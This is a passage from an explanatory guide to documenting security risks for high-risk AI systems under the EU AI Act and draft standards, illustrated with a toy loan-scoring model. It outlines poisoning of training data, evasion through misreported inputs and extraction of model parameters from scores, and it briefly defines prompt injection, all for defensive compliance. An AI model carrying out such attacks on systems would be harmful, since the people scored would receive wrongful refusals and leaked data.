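# Risk-assessment documentation for high-risk AI systems: machine-learning threats, defences and incident reporting

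## What a risk assessment for a machine-learning system is

A risk assessment for a machine-learning system is a written account of what could go wrong with the system, through an attack or its own errors. It lists the possible causes of harm, how likely and how serious each one is, what the developers have done about it and what risk remains. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires one for high-risk AI systems, which face strict rules because they are used in areas such as hiring, credit, public benefits and medical devices. The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops the system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or public office, is the deployer.

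The method comes from information security and is older than the AI Act. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* in 2002 and replaced it in 2012. The file that a manufacturer must compile before selling a product comes from product safety, and Smuha describes the AI Act as essentially product-safety legislation in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. Knowledge of the attacks comes from research on adversarial machine learning. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the first poisoning attacks, which tamper with the data a model learns from, targeted computer-worm signature generation (2006) and spam filtering (2008).

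### How a model learns, and what that exposes

Take a model that screens loan applications. A software firm builds it and a lender uses it. The firm starts from records of past loans, each with some facts about the borrower and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". A very simple model might use only two facts, monthly income in thousands of euros (x₁) and the number of loans the applicant already has (x₂), and turn them into an estimated probability of repayment:

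p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

During training, an algorithm adjusts b, w₁ and w₂ until the loss, a measure of error over all the past loans, is as small as it can get. The lender then uses the trained model to calculate p for new applicants, whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Engineers call this second stage inference, or deployment. Suppose training has produced b = −1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.5, and the lender approves anyone who scores above 0.8. An applicant with €3,000 a month and two existing loans gets z = 1 and p = 0.73, so the lender refuses the loan. Large models have millions or billions of such numbers, known as parameters, and training sets them in much the same way.

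Because the parameters are learned from data, anyone who can alter the data can alter the parameters. A few hundred invented loan records may be enough to shift w₂ and so affect the decision on every later applicant. The program's code stays the same, so a code review would not detect the change.

An attacker can also cause errors without breaking into the system. If the refused applicant leaves one loan off the form, z rises to 1.5 and p to 0.82, and the lender approves the loan. The same lie would also work against a hand-written rule. But in models with thousands of inputs, such as the pixels of a scanned payslip, many changes too small for a person to notice can add up to the same shift in z.

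A model's answers can also leak information. The toy model contains three unknown numbers, and an attacker can solve for them using the exact scores of three suitably different applicants. Bigger models are harder to copy, but Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that use only queries to reconstruct training data or find out whether it included a particular record. If a lender's model were attacked this way, a stranger could learn who once took out a loan.

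All this is in addition to ordinary attacks on servers, passwords and networks, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to traditional cybersecurity. They also leave out failures that involve no attacker, such as inaccuracy. A provider under the AI Act must cover both, because Article 15 requires resilience against errors and faults as well as against hostile third parties (reproduced in the cybersecurity guide from AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, 2025).

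Defences for machine-learning systems are weaker than those in some older parts of computer security. Modern cryptography often rests on algorithms that mathematicians have proved secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that researchers have begun to prove limits on what common defences can achieve. Most defences are empirical, meaning that people use them because they seem to work. A new attack may defeat them, so in practice a provider can rarely record a threat as eliminated.

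A system with a fragile model may still comply with the law. The Joint Research Centre's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), an analysis of the draft Act by the European Commission's science service, concludes that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole, so a provider can make up for a fragile model with measures around it. In the loan case, a clerk who checks the declared debts against a credit register protects the system better than any change to w₂. But the Centre adds that compliance may not be feasible for some high-risk systems built on emerging techniques.

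### Risk and the words around it

Suppose the software firm retrains the model every month on records that independent brokers upload. The trained model and the loan records are *assets*, things worth protecting. Nobody checks the uploads, which is a *vulnerability*, a weakness an attacker can exploit. The *threat*, the possible cause of harm, is that a broker uploads fake records of defaults by borrowers who resemble a rival's clients, most of whom live in one district. The next version of the model would refuse creditworthy applicants from that district.

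*Likelihood* is the chance that this happens within some period, and *severity* is how bad it would be. The Act defines *risk* as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). The July 2026 amendment left that wording unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. As an example with invented numbers, if the firm estimates a one-in-ten chance of the attack each year and expects an attack to cause 400 wrongful refusals before anyone notices, the risk is 40 wrongful refusals a year on average. Multiplying is only one way to combine likelihood and severity, and often there are no numbers to multiply.

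The firm then starts matching uploads against bank statements and comparing refusal rates by district. It now puts the chance at one in fifty and the damage at 50 refusals, which averages one refusal a year. The risk that remains after these measures is the *residual risk*. One of the definitions in NIST's glossary entry for the term counts only responses that an organisation has documented and performed, so a check that the firm plans to introduce next spring does not yet reduce the residual risk.

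The two traditions differ on whose harm counts. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, the 2012 successor to the guide of 2002, also makes risk a function of harm and likelihood. It lists harms to the organisation's own operations and assets first, then harms to individuals, other organisations and the nation. The Act's rules on risk management, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, concern risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The broker's attack loses the lender a little business, so a conventional security review might rank it near the bottom. But it also denies credit to the people in that district, perhaps on grounds that amount to discrimination. A provider that copies its existing security scores into the AI Act file will therefore rank its risks in the wrong order.

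### What the attacker can see

Attackers differ in how much they know about the loan model. A disgruntled engineer at the software firm is what researchers call a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's structure and settings. A fraudster using the web form is a black-box attacker, who may be able to submit applications and see the answers but knows little or nothing else. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge. A former employee might remember how the model is built but not have its parameters, or a competitor might hold loan data similar to the model's training data.

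Most outsiders start in the black-box position, and Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks the most practical. Testing against an attacker who knows everything is still useful because it shows the worst case. Their definition of white-box knowledge also includes the defences, so this testing can identify those that fail once an attacker knows about them and are therefore unsuitable to rely on for years.

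A useful entry in the risk file states both what the assumed attacker knows and what the attacker can do, because one does not imply the other. The engineer may be able to read the parameters without having permission to change them, and the broker can change the training data without ever seeing the model.

AESIA warns that unauthorised access to a system's assets can turn a black-box attack into a grey-box or white-box one. An ordinary security failure, such as a stolen password, can therefore make AI-specific attacks stronger too. A provider that has tested only against black-box attackers is relying on its file server to stay secure.

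### Impact assessments and model cards

A security risk assessment is often confused with an impact assessment. The security assessment describes how someone could make the system misbehave or leak information, and what defences are in place. An impact assessment describes whom the use of the system will affect, and how, even if nobody attacks it. For example, a loan model might refuse most recent immigrants because they have no credit history in the country. A purely security-focused assessment would miss this problem because it involves no attacker or breach.

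The AI Act requires certain deployers to carry out a specific kind of risk assessment, called a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, these deployers include public bodies and private firms that provide public services. The Commission's *Recital 96* page, from the Act's explanatory preamble, adds banks and insurers as examples. Before first using the system, the deployer describes how it will use it, how often and for how long, which groups of people this is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system and where people can complain. It then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on the market.

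Risk management under Article 9 also covers harm to fundamental rights when no attacker is involved, so the provider's file and the deployer's assessment overlap. But the provider's duty extends only to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. The provider has little control over how a particular lender treats the people it turns down, so the lender, as deployer, has to deal with that risk.

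A model card covers much less than a risk assessment. It is a short description that developers publish alongside a model, usually with its intended use, the data behind it, its measured performance and its known limits. A card might report that the loan model predicts repayment correctly for 94% of test applicants, but those applicants were not trying to fool it. Model cards usually don't describe potential attackers, estimate the likelihood of an attack or cover the surrounding system. A provider can therefore draw on a model card for the system description but will need to write the rest of the risk assessment.

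### From system description to incident report

The AI Act's name for the provider's file is technical documentation. The minimum contents, on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, run from a description of the system through tests and cybersecurity measures to risk management and the plan for monitoring the system in use. An incident report comes later and separately, if something goes wrong. Together these make a chain, which for the broker's attack might look like this:

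| Link | What it records | The loan model |
|---|---|---|
| System description | What the system is, what goes into it and who has access | Monthly retraining on records that brokers upload |
| Threats | Who could cause harm, and by what route | A broker uploads invented defaults |
| Measures | What the provider has done about it | Staff match uploads against bank statements |
| Tests | Evidence that the measures work | Developers plant fake records in a copy of the data and count how many the check catches |
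| Residual risk | What remains, and why that is acceptable | About one wrongful refusal a year, with the firm's reasons for accepting it |
| Monitoring | What the provider watches after release | Refusal rates by district |
| Incident report | What happened, whom it harmed and what followed | Refusals in one district triple, and the firm traces them to a batch of uploads |

The links between the parts of a risk assessment matter more than the parts themselves. If the system description leaves out the brokers, nobody will think of an attack by a broker, and there will be no measure to test. AESIA asks for a process that starts from the identified risks, links them to vulnerabilities and lets the organisation demonstrate that it has applied the controls. An auditor should be able to trace any measure back to a threat and see how the organisation handled each threat.

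Data from monitoring also feeds back into the risk assessment. Article 9 requires providers to use it to evaluate further risks, and treats risk management as a continuous process over the system's whole life. NIST says more generally that the validity of any assessment is "bounded in time", because systems, threats and surroundings change. An assessment can go out of date quickly if the model is retrained every month.

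The provider writes the file before the system goes on the market and keeps it up to date. The European Commission's *Article 11* page lists its intended readers as national authorities and notified bodies, which are outside organisations officially approved to test and certify products. The page does not list the deployer, who instead receives the instructions for use. AESIA wants these instructions to list the threats that the system faces in operation. It also advises a lender that runs the model on its own servers to add the model and its data to the lender's inventory of assets. Other auditors may read the file too. In one of AESIA's examples, a workplace attendance system, the provider schedules internal reviews every quarter and an external audit every year.

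The file is not neutral, because its legal purpose is to demonstrate that the system complies and the organisation that compiles it wants to sell the system. Readers therefore have good reason to read the test evidence before the prose around it. Annex IV requires the file to include test logs, along with test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

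## What laws and standards require the documents to contain

The firm behind the loan model has until 2 December 2027 to finish its file. The AI Act originally set a deadline of 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it for systems that, like the loan model, are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III of the Act. For systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

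A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Neither the amended Article 111 nor the recital that explains it defines a significant change. A firm that retrains its model every month and wants to rely on this exemption would be wise to record each retraining and its reasons for concluding that the design has not changed significantly.

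### The Act's duties in the order a provider meets them

Article 9 requires risk management, and most of the file records its results. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended, and estimates their size under both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It adds any risks found through monitoring, then chooses measures to address them. It is foreseeable that some applicants will leave a debt off the form, so that case belongs in the analysis even if the firm's security team would not call it an attack.

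The article also sets the order in which the provider must address risks. The provider first removes or reduces a risk through design, as far as is technically feasible. It then adds controls for any remaining risk, and gives the deployer information and, where appropriate, training. If the firm could have built a check on uploads, it therefore cannot rely instead on a warning in the manual that brokers may upload false records. The provider must also test before release, against metrics and thresholds set in advance, so the document that contains the thresholds should carry an earlier date than the test report.

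Under Article 11 the provider turns this work into technical documentation. Annex IV, which the European Commission reproduces on its AI Act site, sets out the minimum contents in nine points. Most of the security material falls under four headings:

- Point 5 requires a detailed description of the risk management system under Article 9.
- Point 2(g) covers validation and testing, including the procedures, the data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and the signed reports.
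- Point 2(h) reads, in full, "cybersecurity measures put in place".
- Point 9 requires a description of how the provider will evaluate the system after release, including the post-market monitoring plan under Article 72.

Article 11 requires the file to demonstrate compliance and give the authorities enough information to check it. A bare list of measures does little to demonstrate compliance, so half a page about firewalls is not enough, even though the five words of point 2(h) would allow it if read alone.

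The remaining points also matter to a security reader. They require the provider to describe any pre-trained models and third-party tools it used, where the training data came from, the foreseeable sources of risk and the changes made over the system's life. Under point 7, the provider must list the harmonised standards it applied or, if it applied none, describe its own solutions in detail. No harmonised standard for AI cybersecurity exists yet, so for now every provider has to describe its cybersecurity solutions in detail.

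The European Commission has to draw up a simplified documentation form for small and medium-sized companies and for "small mid-caps", which have just outgrown that category. Notified bodies have to accept the form. It simplifies only the presentation, and companies still have to supply the elements listed in Annex IV. If a product, such as a medical device, already needs a technical file under another EU law, the manufacturer compiles one set of documents for both laws.

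Article 15(5) supplies the detail that point 2(h) lacks. As the European Commission's *Article 15* page shows, the Act names particular kinds of attack that the technical solutions should address. The full list has five entries:

1. data poisoning, which manipulates the training data;
2. model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training;
3. adversarial examples, inputs designed to cause a mistake;
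4. confidentiality attacks, which extract information the system should keep secret;
5. model flaws, weaknesses in the model itself.

For each of these, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, "where appropriate". That qualifier lets a provider leave out measures for attacks that don't apply to its system. The loan firm trains a small model from scratch, so it has no pre-trained component to poison, and it can explain that in two sentences. Writing "not applicable" with a reason, rather than leaving the row empty, gives an auditor something to check. The list is a minimum. It does not name prompt injection, for example, in which someone hides instructions in the text that a language model reads.

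Some systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements. Under the 2026 amendment, such a system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets that law's conditions. According to the EU's recitals, this holds only as far as the declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers those requirements. A provider that signs the declaration without evidence on poisoning or evasion still has a gap in its documentation.

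Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system for the whole company, in addition to the Annex IV documentation for each system. Its written policies, procedures and instructions must cover thirteen subjects, including design control, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring, the reporting of serious incidents under Article 73, and who is accountable for what. The amended article makes these requirements proportionate to the organisation's size without lowering the required level of protection. A bank that builds its own loan model can meet much of Article 17 by following the governance rules that already apply to it under financial law, except for the parts on risk management, monitoring and incident reporting. The software firm has to write all of the documentation because it is not a bank and cannot rely on those rules.

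A provider that buys in a model or tool also needs a written agreement with the supplier. Under the amended Article 25, the agreement specifies the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If a provider builds on a free image-processing library, there may be nobody obliged to answer its security questions, so the file should record what the provider checked itself.

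Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market. AESIA's *Technical documentation guideline*, a companion to its cybersecurity guide, includes criteria for this retention. A model retrained monthly could go through 120 versions in ten years, and an investigator looking into refusals from March 2029 will want the documentation as it stood that month.

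Most Annex III systems, including the loan model, do not need an outside body to approve their file before release. According to the recitals of the European Union's AI Act, notified bodies currently have a role only for the biometric systems on that list. So the first outsider to read the loan firm's file may be an authority that has already received a complaint.

### The draft cybersecurity standard

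The Act describes outcomes and leaves much of the method to technical standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing at the Commission's request. The draft standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). When the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. The full draft of prEN 18282 is on sale, and its contents list, introduction and many of its definitions are free.

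Clause 5 sets up the framework, including how threats, vulnerabilities and measures relate. The provider's analysis starts in clause 6 with the "relevant circumstances", which are the operational context, the assets that matter for security and the way the system is deployed. CEN-CENELEC define circumstances as short-term conditions and the environment as long-term physical, digital and organisational factors. For the loan model, the lender's computer network is part of the environment, while a staff shortage that leaves broker uploads unchecked for a month is a circumstance. The shortage may increase the risk of an attack more than the network does.

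Clause 7 covers vulnerabilities and clause 8 covers threats. This order helps because the provider looks for weak points before it has to imagine who might exploit them. The unchecked upload would appear under clause 7 even if nobody at the firm had thought of a dishonest broker. Each clause includes a part that links its results to those of the other clause and to the measures. Under clause 9, the provider then determines which cybersecurity risks are relevant and connects their acceptance to the risk controls for the whole system.

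Clause 10, on measures, is the longest. It takes the five threats from Article 15(5) and goes through the same five kinds of measure for each, which makes 25 parts, and adds a further part on generative AI. For the broker's data poisoning, one row of this grid might look as follows:

| Kind of measure | Purpose | The loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop the attack from happening or succeeding | Only brokers with a contract and a verified identity can upload records |
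| Detect | Notice an attack or an attempt | Staff match uploads against bank statements |
| Respond | Act at once when someone notices an attack | The firm suspends the broker's account and stops the next retraining |
| Resolve | Remove the cause and repair the damage | Developers delete the false records and retrain, and the lender reviews the refusals |
| Control | Limit the consequences over time while the system keeps running | No single broker can supply more than 2% of the training records |

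The word "control" is likely to cause confusion because security staff use it for any safeguard, as AESIA does throughout its guide. In prEN 18282 it means a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of attacks over time. A firm that copies its "controls" into the last row of the grid will fill it with preventive measures and may not notice that it has nothing to contain an attack that gets through. "Detect" is also broader than it may seem, since it covers attempted attacks and applies during training as well as in operation.

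Clause 11 covers testing for resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model or algorithm. It also covers red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker and may combine several methods. Other parts cover the events that trigger new tests, for which monthly retraining is an obvious candidate, and what the testers assume the attacker knows. The final part covers acceptance criteria. Without these, someone reading that 30% of attacks succeeded may not know whether the system passed.

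Clause 12 lists what to write down, and it largely repeats the sequence of the earlier clauses:

- the relevant circumstances (12.2)
- the vulnerabilities (12.3)
- the threats (12.4)
- the cybersecurity risks (12.5)
- the technical measures and the testing (12.6)
- the instructions for use (12.7)

A firm that keeps notes while it works through clauses 6 to 11 will already have most of this. If it starts with clause 12 instead, it will have to reconstruct its reasons afterwards, and will probably record better reasons than it had at the time.

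The CEN-CENELEC draft also allows the provider to use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", because AI security techniques are not equally mature for every type of system. The provider must be able to justify these measures in the technical documentation. For example, if a training method that hides individual borrowers makes the loan model much less accurate, the firm might train the model normally and instead give applicants a yes or no without the exact score.

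This rule is sensible because many defences are weak, and it fits the Joint Research Centre's view that measures outside the model can make up for a fragile one. But it relies heavily on the written justification, and providers could easily come to read "reasonably" as "cheaply". A convincing justification would name the technique the provider rejected, explain why it does not work for this system and include test results for the alternative.

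CEN-CENELEC opened the enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment on a draft, on 7 May 2026. It had been planned for 27 August 2025. The catalogue entry lists the standard as unpublished and not harmonised, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. Following the standard creates no presumption of compliance until it is cited in the Official Journal, which is a separate step from publication. The cover page warns that the text may change and should not be referred to as a European Standard. A provider using the draft now should record the date of the version it followed.

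### The companion standard on risk management

The methods in prEN 18282 produce findings about AI-specific security, which the provider then considers within the risk management of the whole system rather than in a separate risk management system. The draft standard for whole-system risk management is prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also from May 2026. It covers the process from the analysis of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, through testing and risk control, to the overall residual risk and what the provider learns after release. Two of its headings name documents, the risk management plan and the risk management file.

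In the loan case, the security team would use prEN 18282 to find that a broker could poison the training data and to choose measures against this. The risk management team would use prEN 18228 to assess how wrongful refusals would affect people in the district, along with risks that involve no attacker. It would compare the result with the firm's criteria for acceptable risk. CEN-CENELEC require providers to set objective criteria but do not specify an acceptable level.

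The two drafts treat risk differently. prEN 18282 defines cybersecurity risk as potential loss or disruption from an incident affecting the AI system, and a note refers to harm to an organisation. prEN 18228 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and CEN-CENELEC state that they do not intend it for managing risks that organisations face. As with older security scores, the safest course is to take only the finding ("a broker can shift refusals in one district") from the security assessment and to estimate the harm to people from scratch.

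### Guidance available before the standards arrive

AESIA wrote its guide for the period before harmonised standards exist. The guide, last revised on 10 December 2025, is not legally binding, and it predates the amendment of July 2026. Its value is that it contains a short minimum list. AESIA wants the technical documentation to include at least:

- the AI cybersecurity plan, with its scope and objectives
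- the assets and actors identified in the analysis
- the vulnerabilities and controls relating to data poisoning
- the vulnerabilities and controls relating to adversarial attacks
- the vulnerabilities and controls relating to defects in the model, including how the provider prevents and detects them

The provider should also document the parameters it uses to measure and monitor security, the techniques it used to assess and reduce risks, and how it will maintain them. The instructions for use should explain any indicators of correct operation in terms non-specialists can understand.

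These five items work better as a check that nothing basic is missing than as chapter headings. AESIA uses "adversarial attacks" broadly, to include attempts to extract training data or copy the model, so the fourth item covers at least two of the Act's threats. The list also has no separate item for the signed test reports that Annex IV requires.

### How other frameworks compare

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published EN 304 223, its baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, in December 2025. It is based on a British code of practice and has thirteen principles, one of which is entirely about documentation. Under the standard, developers keep an audit trail of the system's design and their maintenance plans. They record where training data came from, the system's limits and its likely failure modes, and they log changes to system prompts, the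 standing instructions given to a language model. They also publish cryptographic hashes, short digital fingerprints that customers can use to verify that nobody has altered a model file. Unlike prEN 18282, EN 304 223 is already a European Standard, but it is voluntary and was not written to give a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance on security threats to AI systems. It is closest to prEN 18282 in subject, and CEN-CENELEC adapted their definitions of data poisoning and model theft from its draft, which they still cited as a draft in May 2026. It helps providers describe threats and possible countermeasures, but as guidance it contains no requirements that a company could be certified against.

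Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The company must document its AI policy, its assessments of risk and of the impact on people and society, and a statement of which controls it applies and why. These requirements overlap with Article 17 of the AI Act, and an annex to prEN 18282 recommends an AI management system as an organisational measure. However, a company's certificate is little evidence of whether a particular loan model resists poisoning, and it does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

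In the United States, NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations that follow it document the system's intended purpose and context, their evaluation of its security and resilience, and the residual risks to buyers and users. They also document the risks that they cannot or will not measure, which Annex IV does not explicitly require. This is useful because readers often mistake an unmeasured risk for a low one. The framework does not prescribe a documentation format or a passing threshold.

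The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to the European approach, though only for medical devices. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance on what manufacturers of AI-enabled devices should submit before sale. It recommends including a device description, a risk management file, details of the data and the model's development, validation results, a plan for monitoring performance and a section on cybersecurity. The guidance names data poisoning, model evasion and model theft among the threats. FDA guidance is not binding, but since 2023 federal law has required makers of internet-connectable devices to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. For devices that need its authorisation, the FDA also reviews the submission before the product goes on sale. The European loan model faces stricter written requirements, but a regulator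 may not review its documentation beforehand.

### What existing documentation leaves out

Many providers will begin with documents they already have, such as model cards and datasheets (which describe datasets), but these are a poor starting point for security. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reviewed research published since 2019 and found that neither format has a dedicated security section. The original model card has nine sections and covers security only indirectly, among the risks and harms under "ethical considerations". Datasheets cover related matters, such as sensitive data and access from outside the organisation, but contain no questions about attacks.

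Documentation often omits what the templates ask for. Appel cites an analysis by Liang and colleagues in which fewer than half of the models had a model card, and fewer than 20% of the cards had a completed section on risks, limitations and biases. The people filling in the cards may not know what to write. In interviews by Boenisch and colleagues, almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, yet 24% had not heard of any of the common attack types mentioned to them.

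Appel proposes a tenth section for model cards, in five parts. The first describes what makes the model an attractive or easy target, including how sensitive its data is, who has access and whether an attacker could make money. The second gives the sources of the training and evaluation data and any steps to clean them. The third lists protections applied to the model itself. The fourth covers defences against copying and data extraction, such as limits on the number of queries, and the fifth reports security tests and their results. Datasheets would gain four questions:

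- Does the dataset's purpose put it at increased risk of attack?
- Did its creators take measures against adversarial attacks?
- Is there a list of known successful attacks on it?
- Will it receive security updates?

The question about past attacks is the most valuable of these, because a provider that downloads a popular dataset has few other ways to find out about them. For example, if brokers had corrupted a public collection of loan records, everyone who trained on it would want to know. The proposal still falls short of a risk assessment because it has no place for residual risk or for what the provider will do if an attack succeeds.

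Appel acknowledges that a public model card with a security section may help attackers, that developers who lack the information may leave the section incomplete or write something false, and that a longer template does not make anyone more willing to fill it in. Helping attackers and unwillingness are smaller problems under the AI Act, where the file goes to authorities and is compulsory, but missing knowledge is a problem in both settings. There is also no evidence yet that the extra section makes systems safer. Appel suggests testing this by attacking systems documented with and without it and comparing how often the attacks succeed.

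### The complaint about cost and vagueness

Companies have complained that the Act's duties cost too much and are too vague to follow. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. In the recitals to the 2026 amendment, the legislators concede part of the complaint. They describe the burden as "heavier than expected" and blame late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. They also accept that the original definition of a safety component was too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems were high-risk.

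Article 15 is vague about how much work it requires. Cybersecurity measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and they must address the five threats "where appropriate". A small firm cannot tell from this whether it needs two weeks of testing or six months. It risks a fine if it does too little, and a competitor with less documentation can undercut its prices if it does too much.

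The European Union replies that the duties address risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks, which existing product laws do not cover. Companies can build the new assessment into the risk and quality management they already have, and the Commission must publish guidelines on how to do this for regulated products by 1 August 2027. Smaller companies get the simplified form. Broad wording also keeps the law from locking in defences chosen in 2024 that attackers may since have beaten.

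The reply answers the complaint about vagueness better than the one about cost. European product law commonly sets general duties and leaves the detail to standards, which works reasonably well once the standards exist. CEN-CENELEC intend prEN 18282 to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a solution is adequate. If the final text does so, it will resolve much of the complaint about Article 15. The complaint will still apply to acceptable risk, because prEN 18228 lets the provider set the level.

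The simplified form saves writing, but security testing is likely to cost more than the writing does, and the form does not make attacks any cheaper to simulate. The postponement also means that applicants for credit, jobs and benefits will wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection.

### A table of contents for the complete file

The following outline combines the legal minimum with the more detailed drafts and guidance. Entries that cite an article or annex refer to the AI Act and become legal duties when the relevant provisions take effect, while the rest are voluntary. The entries follow the order in which the work is done, so that each part can refer back to the one before it.

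| Part of the file | Contents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System description | Intended purpose, versions, connections to other systems, forms of release | Annex IV, point 1 |
| 2. Circumstances, assets and actors | Where and how the system runs, what needs protection, who has access | CEN-CENELEC, prEN 18282, 12.2; AESIA |
| 3. Components and suppliers | Pre-trained models, third-party tools, written agreements | Annex IV, point 2(a); Article 25(4) |
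| 4. Data | Origin, selection and cleaning; known attacks on the dataset | Annex IV, point 2(d); Appel for the attacks |
| 5. Limits and human oversight | Expected accuracy, foreseeable failures, how people can intervene | Annex IV, points 2(e) and 3 |
| 6. Risk management | Process, plan and criteria for acceptable risk | Article 9; Annex IV, point 5; CEN-CENELEC, prEN 18228, 4.4 to 4.6 |
| 7. Vulnerabilities | Weak points in data, model, interfaces and configuration | CEN-CENELEC, prEN 18282, 12.3; AESIA |
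| 8. Threats | All five named threats, with reasons where one does not apply | Article 15(5); CEN-CENELEC, prEN 18282, 12.4 |
| 9. Risk register | Likelihood, severity, owner, residual risk | Article 9; CEN-CENELEC, prEN 18282, 12.5 |
| 10. Measures | Prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control; reasons for any alternatives | Annex IV, point 2(h); CEN-CENELEC, prEN 18282, 12.6 |
| 11. Tests | Thresholds set in advance, attacker's assumed knowledge, logs, signed reports | Article 9; Annex IV, point 2(g); CEN-CENELEC, prEN 18282, clause 11 |
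| 12. Instructions for use | Threats in operation, the deployer's own tasks, how to read the indicators | Annex IV, point 1(h); AESIA |
| 13. Changes | Each relevant change and its date, including retraining | Annex IV, point 6 |
| 14. Standards and declaration | Standards applied or solutions used instead; EU declaration of conformity | Annex IV, points 7 and 8 |
| 15. Monitoring and incidents | Monitoring plan and reporting procedure | Annex IV, point 9; Article 17 |
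| 16. Company procedures and retention | Quality management documents, kept with the file for ten years | Articles 17 and 18 |

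## Describing the system and identifying threats

The firm needs to analyse its own loan model to identify the threats to it, rather than copy them from a published list. In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) note that the right security measures depend on an analysis of the specific system. Catalogues of known attacks help, but they are of little use until the firm has described what it is protecting and who can reach it.

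### Intended use and the system boundary

The assessor first writes down what the system is for, in enough detail that a reader could tell when someone is using it for something else. "Supports credit decisions" is too vague. A better version might be: "The system estimates the probability that an adult applying for an unsecured loan of up to €20,000 will repay it. The lender approves scores above 0.8, and a clerk can overrule the result." Under this description, a landlord who uses the score to choose tenants is clearly outside the intended use. If the firm can foresee that use, the analysis should include it as misuse.

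Next, the firm sets a boundary between the parts of the system it will analyse and those it will only make assumptions about. A sensible rule is to include anything that can change the model, its inputs or the use of its answers. The boundary therefore has to include the upload portal as well as the model and server that the engineers control, because the brokers' uploads change the model's parameters every month.

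Some things, such as the credit register and the lender's office network, will stay outside the system boundary. The file should state what the firm assumes about them, for example that only trained clerks can overrule a result. The firm can't enforce this assumption, so it also has to go into the instructions for use.

The draft standard prEN 18282 covers only AI-specific security and leaves ordinary IT security to other standards, but an attacker can exploit weaknesses in both. If the firm assesses its servers separately, the AI file should record where that assessment is and who keeps it up to date.

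### The asset inventory

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, sort machine-learning assets into five categories, which make a reasonable first checklist:

| Category | Typical contents | The loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training and evaluation data, records of human preferences | Past loans, broker uploads, the test set |
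| Model artefacts | Architecture, weights, updates to the weights | The file with b, w₁ and w₂, and all earlier versions |
| Execution surface | Interfaces for queries, hosted notebooks, model registries | The web form and the service that returns the score |
| Supply chain | Libraries, container images, build settings | The statistics library and the retraining script's other dependencies |
| Operational metadata | Experiment records, data lineage, dashboards, audit logs | The upload log and the refusal rates by district |

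The checklist has no obvious place for settings. CEN-CENELEC define a system's configuration as its parameters, system prompts, execution settings and integration settings. In the loan system, the approval threshold of 0.8 is part of this configuration. Someone who raises it to 0.9 will cause more wrongful refusals than most poisoning attacks, without touching the data or the model. For the same reason, the system prompt needs its own row if the system is built on a language model. The draft standard also has an annex of AI-specific assets, which is normative (part of the requirements).

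Each row should give the asset's owner, location and version, and list separately who can read the asset and who can change it. It should also describe what would happen if the asset leaked, changed or became unavailable. Logs are easy to forget. The upload log is the only record of which broker supplied which loan, so an attacker who can delete it can poison the data and leave the firm unable to find the source.

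There is no correct number of rows. It makes sense to split an asset in two when different people can change its parts. The training records and the test set may be stored in the same folder, but a broker who can write to both could poison both, and the firm would then test a poisoned model on poisoned data.

### Data flows and trust boundaries

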